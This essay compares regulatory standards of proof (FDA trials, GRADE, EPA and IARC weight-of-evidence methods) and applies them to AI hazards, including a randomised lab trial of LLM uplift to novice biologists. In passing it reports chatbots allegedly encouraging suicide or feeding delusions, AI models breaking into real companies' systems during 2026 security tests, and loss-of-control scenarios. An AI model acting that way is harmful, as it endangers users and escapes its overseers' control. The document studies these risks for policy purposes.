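# Standards of Proof in Regulatory Science and Their Use for AI Risk

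## What a standard of proof is, and why AI hazards strain it

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a claim as established. Juries apply one in every trial, and regulators apply them too, usually under other names. Before a company may sell a new drug or start up a reactor, an agency has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. Regulatory science is the tests, studies and calculations the agency uses to decide. Governments now face the same kind of decision about artificial intelligence. The claims range from "this chatbot harms some of its users" to "this model could help someone start a pandemic", and for most of them nobody has the records that a toxicologist or an epidemiologist would start with.

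Arguments about evidence often confuse three concepts. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and so who loses if there is none. An evidence hierarchy determines which types of study count most, ranking them by how much people trust their results. A legislature can settle any one of these and leave the others open.

A dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes, which reached the Supreme Court in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), involved all three. Congress had barred companies from selling new tobacco products unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found them "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which is a vague standard. The burden was on the makers, since the FDA had to refuse any application that didn't show the product met this standard. Congress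 did not require one type of study. The FDA could rely on well-controlled investigations, or on other valid scientific evidence if it judged that evidence sufficient.

Two makers of flavoured liquids sent in a review of the literature and, in one case, a survey of users at a single moment. The FDA wanted a randomised trial, a study following the same people over time, or something comparably robust, to establish that dessert and candy flavours had benefits over tobacco-flavoured products. It turned both companies down, in a first wave of denials that covered 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products. The agency did not have to prove that these particular liquids did harm. The evidence was missing, and the gap was the makers' to fill. The justices held unanimously that the FDA had not gone back on its earlier guidance about evidence, while granting that companies may have come away expecting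 "a less demanding standard of proof". (They sent a separate question back to the lower court: the FDA had called marketing plans critical and then, to save time, had not evaluated them.)

### The legal scale, and what courts ask of agencies

American law has three main standards of proof. Most civil cases need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some need clear and convincing evidence, which must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable", according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.7 Burden of Proof*. Criminal convictions need proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Review of the standards of proof (of safety)* (Burdock, 2024) cites scholars who put the preponderance standard at a probability just above 0.5 and reasonable doubt at 0.90 to 0.95, with clear and convincing evidence in between. The same facts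 can meet one standard and fail another, as when a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder and a civil jury then held him liable for the deaths.

Courts apply a different test when someone challenges a regulator's decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies must act, judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice follows from the facts. It loses if it ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, or gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts. Judges may not substitute their own view for the agency's, and they are sometimes especially deferential when an agency makes a prediction on a scientific or technical matter.

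By statute, an agency's findings in formal hearings must be supported by "substantial evidence". The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) concerned a construction worker's application for disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy held 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters, relying partly on private surveys that she declined to hand over. The Court refused to rule such testimony out. Substantial evidence means what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", and the majority wrote that the threshold "is not high". According to the Congressional Research Service, the practical difference between this test and arbitrary-and-capricious review appears nominal.

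In drug law, "substantial evidence" is a much stricter standard that requires adequate and well-controlled studies. The two senses are easy to confuse. Burdock's description of the low administrative threshold, for example, comes partly from a court case about whether a drug worked.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on what an ambiguous statute means, so judges now decide what a word like "safe" requires. Where Congress has used a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", it may have given the agency some discretion, and judges then decide whether the agency has stayed within it. Whether a set of studies meets the standard remains largely the agency's decision, provided it explains its reasoning. For AI, this means that a company asking permission to release a model might face a demanding test from the agency, while the agency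 would face only a modest one from the court if it restricted the model based on a forecast of harm that nobody had yet seen, assuming Congress had given it the power to do so.

### One agency, several standards

The FDA's test of safety varies by product, and its test for food ingredients is strict. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, competent scientists must be reasonably certain that a substance is not harmful when used as intended. The congressional committee behind the 1958 law on food additives said it was not asking for a stronger standard, because nobody can prove beyond all possible doubt that a substance is harmless.

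Cosmetics had a much looser test. From 1975 a maker needed "adequate substantiation" of safety, but nobody defined the term, and a maker who lacked it could still sell the product under a warning label. Congress kept the phrase in 2022, but the U.S. Code now defines it as evidence that qualified experts consider sufficient to support "a reasonable certainty" of safety. This raised the standard for cosmetics from the bottom of the scale to the level required for food ingredients.

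Congress presumed that dietary supplement ingredients already on the market before 15 October 1994 were safe, and left the FDA to show otherwise. For a newer ingredient, according to Pew's *Dietary supplements* (2017), the company must notify the FDA 75 days before sale and supply a history of use or other evidence that the ingredient can reasonably be expected to be safe. Yet the fillers and binders in the same capsule have to meet the food-ingredient test, so a maker must prove more about the filler than about the active ingredient. The FDA's burden for removing a supplement from the market is also lighter than it may look. When it banned one in 2004, the agency took the position that it did not have to prove the substance had caused harm, as The Tan Sheet reported in *DSHEA “Unreasonable Risk” Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm*.

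Burdock, a consultant to industry, ranks these tests on the legal scale. The old cosmetics rule is lowest, followed by new supplement ingredients at about a preponderance, colour additives at clear and convincing evidence, and food ingredients (with cosmetics since 2022) above that. The comparison is Burdock's own, and parts of it look doubtful. The rule for colours requires both "convincing evidence" and reasonable certainty of no harm, so it is hard to see why colours rank below food ingredients. Burdock puts ordinary food at the very top because it is presumed safe. But a presumption only relieves the seller of an apple of the burden of proof. It doesn't set how strong the evidence would have to be if someone did have to prove the apple safe.

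The difference matters when there is no evidence either way. In a 1985 case that Burdock recounts, a drinks company added potassium nitrate to a beverage and argued that nothing indicated it was unsafe in that use. The court held that a lack of evidence of harm does not establish safety. If the substance had been an old supplement ingredient, the same lack of evidence would have allowed it to stay on the market.

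### How medicine ranks studies

Medicine has the most developed method for deciding which studies count. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which researchers began developing in 2000. A panel using GRADE takes all the studies on one outcome, such as deaths within a year, and rates the certainty of their evidence together as high, moderate, low or very low.

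Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers follow people who took the treatment for reasons of their own, start at low, because those people may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect the outcome. (Statisticians call this confounding.) The panel then moves the rating. Five things lower it:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
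- results that disagree from study to study;
- indirectness, where the people, treatment or outcome differ from the ones in question;
- imprecision, usually from too few participants or events;
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished.

Under GRADE, a panel can raise its certainty in observational evidence if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if confounding would, if anything, have hidden it. A doubling of the risk may raise the rating by one level and a fivefold increase by two, which is how a panel could reach high certainty that smoking causes lung cancer without any trials. Newer GRADE guidance also lets observational studies start at high certainty if the panel assesses their confounding with a suitable tool, partly in response to critics who thought the system was unfair to research on diet and slow diseases.

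GRADE measures how good the evidence is but does not set a standard of proof. The panel decides separately what to recommend, weighing benefits, harms, costs and what patients value. The panel can strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence if patients would otherwise probably die.

Most hierarchies put mechanistic evidence near the bottom, next to expert opinion. Mechanistic evidence concerns the steps by which a cause would produce an effect, such as what a chemical does to a cell, or which stage of making a weapon a piece of advice would speed up. Medical researchers have reason to rank it low, since many treatments that should have worked in theory did nothing for patients. The ranking is awkward for AI because mechanistic evidence is often most of what there is. Suppose a panel had to judge the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic from a model's score on a virology test. The panel would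 mark the evidence down for indirectness, since nobody in the test made a pathogen or fell ill. "Very low certainty" would be a fair rating, but a trivial worry with equally thin support would get the same one, so the rating alone gives a regulator little help in choosing between them.

### Sorting AI hazards by the evidence for them

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Its risk is how likely and how large that harm is at the exposures people actually encounter. The Supreme Court had to distinguish the two as early as 1914, when the government tried to condemn flour containing traces of a poisonous bleaching agent. The amounts left in the flour were not poisonous, and according to Burdock, the Court rejected the theory that any detectable poison was enough to condemn it. An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws is likewise a hazard. Its risk depends on who can use it, what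 safeguards are in place, and how well defended the targets are.

Some AI hazards already have reported cases. Lawsuits and press accounts allege that chatbots have fed users' delusions or encouraged suicide. Individual cases are weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows which of these people would have come to harm anyway. Stronger evidence is lacking mostly because researchers have not yet completed the kinds of study that GRADE ranks higher. Such studies are feasible, since many people use chatbots and hospitals and coroners already record the outcomes.

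Other hazards have produced near-misses. During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' computer systems. Anthropic traced its own cases to a misconfiguration that had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. These events were near-misses only in relation to the larger damage that such an intrusion could lead to. Investigators can have a full log of what the system did, which crash investigators rarely get, and can sometimes run the episode again. These records are good evidence that certain steps can happen, but poor evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary use, and even poorer evidence of how often they would end in disaster.

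Other harms have never been observed, such as a pandemic started with AI help, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A few years without such an event are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* years without an event, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* events a year. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a rate of one a year. Showing by track record alone that the rate is below one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without an event, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

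Researchers also cannot run a decisive trial. They can measure what a model is capable of outside real use (a capability evaluation), or compare how well people do a task with and without its help (an uplift trial), but they must then infer the harm from the results. When the evidence is this indirect, the decision depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Gaps in the evidence would keep AI models off the market if Congress treated them as food additives, but would leave them on the market if it treated them as old supplement ingredients.

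Regulators in other fields have faced versions of this problem. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on measures that seemed relevant to advanced AI, including staff expertise, large fines against powerful companies, and how often their regulations use the vocabulary of risk assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA and several financial regulators were in the top 5 per cent. Word counts are a crude measure (the FDA ranked at the very bottom on the vocabulary of uncertainty). The researchers also discarded the measure most relevant to the worst AI hazards, attention to rare and extreme risks, because it gave no valid results. They offered the list as a guide to where to look for precedents, which seems the right way to use it.

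Agencies that assess drugs, chemicals and reactors have taken five positions on what evidence is enough. The FDA approves a drug on the basis of controlled trials, which compare patients who receive it with patients who do not. Chemical regulators and cancer agencies judge by weight of evidence, considering all the evidence together and letting no single type of study decide. Where a trial on people would be unethical or impossible, regulators sometimes accept a test on a substitute, such as an animal, if they have good reason to think it predicts the human result. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company must supply a set package of data before it may sell a substance, and larger tonnages require more data. Nuclear regulators license reactors partly on engineering analysis of accidents that have never happened, estimating their frequency from the failure rates of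 the parts and people involved.

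## Requiring controlled trials: the FDA's standard for drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA substantial evidence of effectiveness, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Controls are needed because patients can get better or worse, or appear to, for reasons other than the drug. Diseases change course on their own, some people feel better because a doctor has given them something, and researchers who hope for a result are inclined to see it. An adequate study must be able to distinguish the drug's effect from these influences, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

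Randomisation is the best way to make the groups in a trial comparable, because they then differ at the start only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Statisticians can adjust an observational study only for traits that someone recorded, such as age or smoking. In observational studies, women who took hormones after the menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't, and doctors prescribed hormones partly for that reason. Then the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, assigned more than 16,000 women at random to hormones or a placebo. Results published in 2002 showed slightly more heart disease among the women on hormones. The women who had chosen hormones in the earlier studies had probably been healthier to begin with.

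Controlled trials can also show that a treatment expected to work doesn't. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed. Of the 755 who went on taking one of the two drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs killed some patients even though, as far as anyone could measure, they had suppressed the irregular beats as intended. Arguments from a mechanism to an outcome, which people often must rely on for AI hazards, can be wrong in the same way.

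### Why the FDA wanted two trials

From 1938 a drugmaker had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The new law called for evidence from "investigations", and the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress also allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if it decides, on the science, that this is enough.

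The usual argument for a second trial is that it reduces the risk of a false positive. By convention, researchers accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will look beneficial in a trial. If a company tests such a drug in two independent trials, the chance that it looks beneficial in both is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

That figure accounts only for chance. If both trials share a flaw, such as a comparison drug that nobody uses any more, the second will tend to produce the same error as the first. The figure also holds only if the company ran just two trials. A company that tested a useless drug five times would have about a 1 in 170 chance of getting at least two favourable results to submit.

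The chance that an approved drug is useless depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work, so it differs from the 1 in 1,600 chance that a useless drug passes both trials. Suppose one in ten works, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. Then 20 per cent of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, and a second trial cuts this to 0.7 per cent. If half of all tested drugs work, only 2.7 per cent of those that pass a single trial are useless, so a second trial helps much less. Requiring both trials also raises the share of working drugs that are rejected from 10 to 19 per cent.

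### The one-trial default of 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, a short article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accepted the arithmetic above but argued that it belonged to a time when companies tested nearly inert substances without knowing much biology. They argued that drug developers today usually know what their product acts on and can check in the patient's blood or tissue whether it does. In terms of the arithmetic, their claim was that a larger share of the drugs that reach a pivotal trial (the late-stage trial on which an approval mainly depends) now work.

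They accepted several kinds of confirmatory evidence:

- mechanistic evidence;
- results in a related disease;
- animal studies;
- results from other drugs of the same class;
- data from ordinary medical practice;
- a second controlled trial.

The FDA could still demand more trials if the drug's mechanism was vague, if the trial had a weakness, or if it measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome. A surrogate outcome stands in for one that patients care about, such as a blood count in place of survival. Prasad and Makary also rightly noted that a second trial does not make up for a poor control group or an analysis devised after seeing the data.

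Their main example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and deaths from the disease later fell enough to show up in national statistics. But they picked imatinib from among the successes. Encainide and flecainide also had a clear mechanism and a good surrogate outcome, and a regulator looking at the evidence before the decisive trial would have had trouble distinguishing these drugs from imatinib.

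The change was smaller in practice than it sounded. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 were supported by a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites a count that puts the share at 66 per cent in 2024. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one from 2017 onward.

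Making one trial the default moves the burden of justifying a second towards the FDA, even though the statute's standard of proof is the same as before. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA used to ask for two studies and consider arguments for accepting one, whereas now one would be enough unless the agency said otherwise. The change mattered most for common conditions, because cancer and rare-disease companies had long relied on single trials. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology official, doubted that even one large trial could reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for something like diabetes, given how many people would take it.

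Other former officials objected mainly to how the agency had made the change. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that Peter Pitts, once an associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the listed factors reasonable but thought the article far too short for a policy. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly headed the FDA's drug centre, said the move to one trial and how the agency announced it had helped persuade him to leave.

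### Mechanism as evidence, and where the policy stands

Makary and Prasad had gone further for very rare diseases in November 2025, when they proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway. Draft guidance followed in February 2026. The pathway covers therapies made for very small groups of patients, or even one person, whose genetic disease has a known biological cause. A randomised trial may be impossible when so few people have the condition. According to Arnold & Porter, the company instead shows that researchers understand the disease well, that the therapy acts on the underlying defect, and that it has hit its target. The company also needs records of how untreated patients fare and evidence that treated patients improve.

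Mechanistic evidence carries a lot of weight here, but only when the other links in the chain of evidence are in place. An argument that an AI model could help a terrorist usually includes a mechanism and some evidence that the model can perform one of the steps, but it has no equivalent of the treated patient whose disease changes course.

In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft of its main guidance on the subject, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. The draft still centres on a single trial but sets stricter requirements than the February article. The trial must be persuasive enough to provide most of the evidence of effectiveness. The confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to substitute for a second trial, and the weaker it is, the more convincing the pivotal trial must be. When companies can measure outcomes that matter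 to patients, the FDA prefers these to surrogates.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA no longer treats the 2.5 per cent threshold as fixed. A single trial that meets it may not be enough if the drug was unlikely to work, and the agency may accept a weaker result if there were already good reasons to expect success. This follows from the calculation about useless drugs above. The approach would be hard to apply to AI. Drug reviewers can look up how often similar drugs have succeeded, but AI experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are, so two honest panels could read the same trial and reach opposite decisions.

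Both officials who devised the policy have since left their posts. Kyle Diamantas took over from Makary as acting commissioner in May and disowned policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, by the regulatory affairs society RAPS. He did so in a private letter to a member of Congress, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). Researchers could no longer tell what official policy was, according to a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Its example was a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, for which the FDA had gone back on its own guidance and demanded another trial.

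The June draft is therefore a better guide than the February article. It was still a draft when comments closed on 22 September 2026, and it does not change the statute. The FDA's leadership changed again at the end of November, when the health secretary named Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

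### Warnings need less evidence than benefits

The FDA accepts much weaker evidence that a drug harms patients than that it helps them. A few well-documented cases of liver failure can change a drug's label, though the FDA would rarely approve a drug on the evidence of a few remarkable recoveries. Under its labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.57, a company must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if causation has not been definitively proved. A boxed warning, the most prominent kind, ordinarily requires clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough when no clinical data exist.

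The difference has practical reasons. Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a reaction that none of 3,000 trial patients had could still affect 1 in 1,000 users, or thousands of people if millions take the drug. It is also hard to justify giving people a drug to find out whether it injures them. And a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban, since doctors can still prescribe the drug. But a mistaken warning can still do harm. When the FDA proposed a warning about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy, several medical organisations objected that the evidence did not support it, according to Legis1. A woman who heeds an unfounded warning may leave a fever untreated.

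A claim that an AI system is dangerous looks more like a drug warning than a claim of benefit. It would be perverse to require two randomised trials before telling anyone about an allegation that a chatbot is encouraging its users to kill themselves. But the labelling rule only covers how much evidence is needed to inform people. Many AI proposals would use claims of danger to delay or block a release, and evidence that justifies a warning may not justify that. The rule also depends on harm having already occurred in patients, or at least in animals, and there are no case reports of an AI-enabled pandemic.

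Developers make the opposite kind of claim when they report that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed the tests for it. By the FDA's logic, this rule-out claim should face the stricter standard, because it comes from the seller in support of its own product. Drug researchers already have a design for such claims. To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, they decide in advance on the largest difference they would tolerate, then enrol enough patients to show that the true difference is smaller. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small enough trial can miss even a large one.

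### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a pivotal trial of an AI hazard. In the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers tested whether large language models help beginners with the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used only harmless materials. Part of their funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which they consulted on the design but which had no authority over it.

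The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

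The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers took many of the precautions that the FDA looks for. Before the trial began, they registered it and its primary outcome, which was completing the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). The people judging the samples did not know which group had submitted them, although the participants knew whether they were using AI. Dropouts counted as failures. The researchers did relax the standard for virus production after the sessions had ended, but before they knew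 who had been in which group.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The table gives the differences with their 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
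|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8 per cent succeeding in the AI group and 55.3 per cent in the other. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and it was significant. However, the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days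 sooner, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the logs, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. These problems may partly explain why the effect was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

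### What a null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues had planned for the share of people completing the central tasks to rise from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, an increase of 21.6 percentage points. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted an increase of 15 points. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 6.9 points, so the trial rules out effects as large as either figure, at least for novices like these using the models of mid-2025.

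The result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. If the true rate were 6.6 per cent without AI and 13.2 per cent with it, the difference would be 6.6 points, just inside the interval. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard sample-size formula, if AI made no difference, researchers would need about 620 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of excluding a doubling, and about 1,800 in each to have the same chance of excluding a 1.5-fold increase. A GRADE panel would mark the trial down for imprecision.

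Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would attempt such a thing and how many could already succeed, which no laboratory trial can measure. The trial could overstate the real risk, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. It could also understate the risk, because a determined group might include a trained biologist. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do. It also reports that in another 2026 study, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. If both results hold, AI has so far helped much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an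 estimate of the worst case, and AI models have advanced since the trial.

Not everyone shares their caution. In November 2026 the developer Reflection ran a small trial, with no laboratory work, to see whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than a rival, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was an extreme outlier, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material help. That conclusion does not follow, because a comparison of two models can suggest which one helps more, but both could help a great deal and still score equally. In any case, a small trial with a non-significant result cannot rule out much. The FDA would not accept such a result from a drug company as proof of no difference.

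### Which AI hazards researchers could randomise

Researchers can randomise AI assistance wherever the outcome is harmless or the harm is small and reversible. Hong and colleagues point to earlier trials in education, software development and political persuasion, whose results often contradicted those of tests on the models alone. Researchers could use the same design to study attacks on computer networks, with volunteers trying to break into an isolated copy of a company's systems. They could also test for discrimination in hiring by sending an AI screening tool thousands of identical CVs with randomly assigned names, which requires no human subjects.

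Testing whether chatbots affect suicide risk is harder, but more feasible than it looks. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a trial would need some 225,000 people in each group for a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Few drug companies could afford a trial that large. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could switch on a new safety feature for a random half of them and compare suicide rates between the two halves. It would need users' consent and access to death records, and if it already had good reason to think the feature saved lives, withholding it from the other half would be unethical. Trials of milder outcomes, such as loneliness or hours of sleep, would be much easier, but these outcomes are only surrogates for suicide.

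Control groups without AI will also become harder to find. Even in a supervised laboratory with AI sites blocked, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools. To compare people with and without AI for a year outside a laboratory, a researcher would have to keep half of them away from search engines, office software and most of their colleagues.

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial of the largest hazards, such as a pandemic or loss of control. No ethics board would let them cause the event in one group, and a pandemic would spread to the control group. They can run randomised trials of single steps towards these events, such as whether a novice can grow cells or whether a model disobeys an instruction in a simulation.

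## Weighing all the evidence: how the EPA, European agencies and IARC judge chemicals

Researchers may not randomise people to a suspected poison, so regulators can't get a controlled human trial of a pesticide and have to use other kinds of study, all of which have flaws. Epidemiologists can follow farmers who spray the chemical, but they also breathe diesel fumes and handle other pesticides. Toxicologists can randomise rats and mice, but rodents may respond differently from people. With only 50 or so animals in a group, the doses also usually have to be far above anything a person would encounter for extra tumours to be noticeable. Cell biologists can test whether a chemical damages DNA in a dish, but a living body might repair much of that damage.

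The best argument for judging these studies together is that they go wrong in different ways. Diesel fumes can't explain tumours in laboratory rats, and a quirk of rat biology can't explain lymphoma in farmers. Suppose one in ten suspected chemicals really does cause cancer, and each line of evidence against a chemical is three times as likely to turn up if it causes cancer as if it doesn't. One line raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent, two raise it to 50, and three to 75. A regulator who ignored every study that wasn't convincing by itself would stay at 10. (The sum assumes that the lines of evidence err independently. If one company paid for all of them, they may not.)

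### The Red Book and the choice of defaults

The drawback is that competent people can weigh the same studies and disagree. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and other agencies got "wildly different risk estimates" from the same data, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay on what AI policy can learn from environmental health.

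One reason was that the FDA converted animal doses to human doses by body weight, while the EPA used surface area. Small animals have more surface area for their weight, so the EPA's method produced an estimate of human risk about six times as high as the FDA's from the same rat study, and about thirteen times as high from the same mouse study.

Agencies also disagreed about what happens at low doses. Suppose an extra 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. If risk falls in a straight line to zero, a thousandth of that dose causes tumours in an extra 1 in 10,000 rats, but if that smaller dose is below a threshold for harm, it causes none. Testing more rats won't settle the question, because no laboratory could afford enough of them to detect one extra tumour in 10,000.

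Congress asked for a study of the problem, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. It divided the work into four steps:

- hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
- dose-response assessment: how does the harm vary with the dose?
- exposure assessment: how much of it do people actually encounter?
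- risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain?

The committee distinguished all four steps from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. It advised against moving the assessments to a separate central body, a proposal some in Congress supported. It recommended that agencies write down in advance the assumptions, called defaults, that they would use where the science left a gap. The straight line at low doses is one such default. Written defaults made disagreements easier to locate, though whoever chooses them still has a lot of influence over the result.

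### How the EPA classifies a suspected carcinogen

Under the EPA's cancer guidelines of 2005, assessors review the human, animal and mechanistic studies and write a narrative explaining how they fit together. In judging whether an association is causal, they draw on Bradford Hill's viewpoints, a list of nine considerations. They then choose one of five descriptors:

- carcinogenic to humans;
- likely to be carcinogenic to humans;
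- suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential;
- inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential;
- not likely to be carcinogenic to humans.

"Not likely" is a finding in its own right and needs robust data, such as well-run negative studies in two animal species. A chemical that nobody has tested properly gets "inadequate information". (AI developers who report that a model showed no dangerous capability could use the same pair of labels.)

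Assessors use mechanistic evidence to establish what the guidelines call the mode of action, the sequence of key events by which a chemical produces tumours. This evidence can raise or lower concern about a chemical. D-limonene, a chemical in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that those rats make in large amounts and people do not, so the tumours are weak evidence of human risk. The mode of action also determines how the EPA estimates risk at low doses. The agency extrapolates in a straight line if a chemical mutates DNA or its mode of action is unknown, and assumes a threshold only when there is evidence for one.

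For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act has since 2016 required the EPA to use the "best available science" and to decide on the "weight of the scientific evidence". Congress defined neither phrase, but it required the agency to consider such things as whether a method suits its purpose, how well the researchers documented their work, and whether anyone independent has checked it. In 2017 the EPA defined best available science as science that is "reliable and unbiased", which gives little guidance. Its definition of weight of evidence was more useful because it required a systematic review under a "pre-established protocol". The agency dropped both definitions in 2024 and proposed adding definitions again in 2025.

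### The European and IARC methods

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, published general guidance on weight of evidence in 2017. Assessors first assemble the studies and sort them into lines of evidence. They then weigh each line for reliability (how correct a study's result is likely to be) and relevance (how well it answers the question). Finally, they combine the lines, considering how consistent they are, and state how uncertain the conclusion is. EFSA lets them combine the lines by written judgement or with a statistical model, as long as they explain what they did.

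The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, leaves less open at the last step. Its working groups of outside scientists rate the evidence from humans and from animals as sufficient, limited or inadequate. (They have another rating for evidence that suggests no effect, but seldom use it.) They rate mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. Set rules then convert the ratings into a group:

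| Group | Usual route into it |
|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans |
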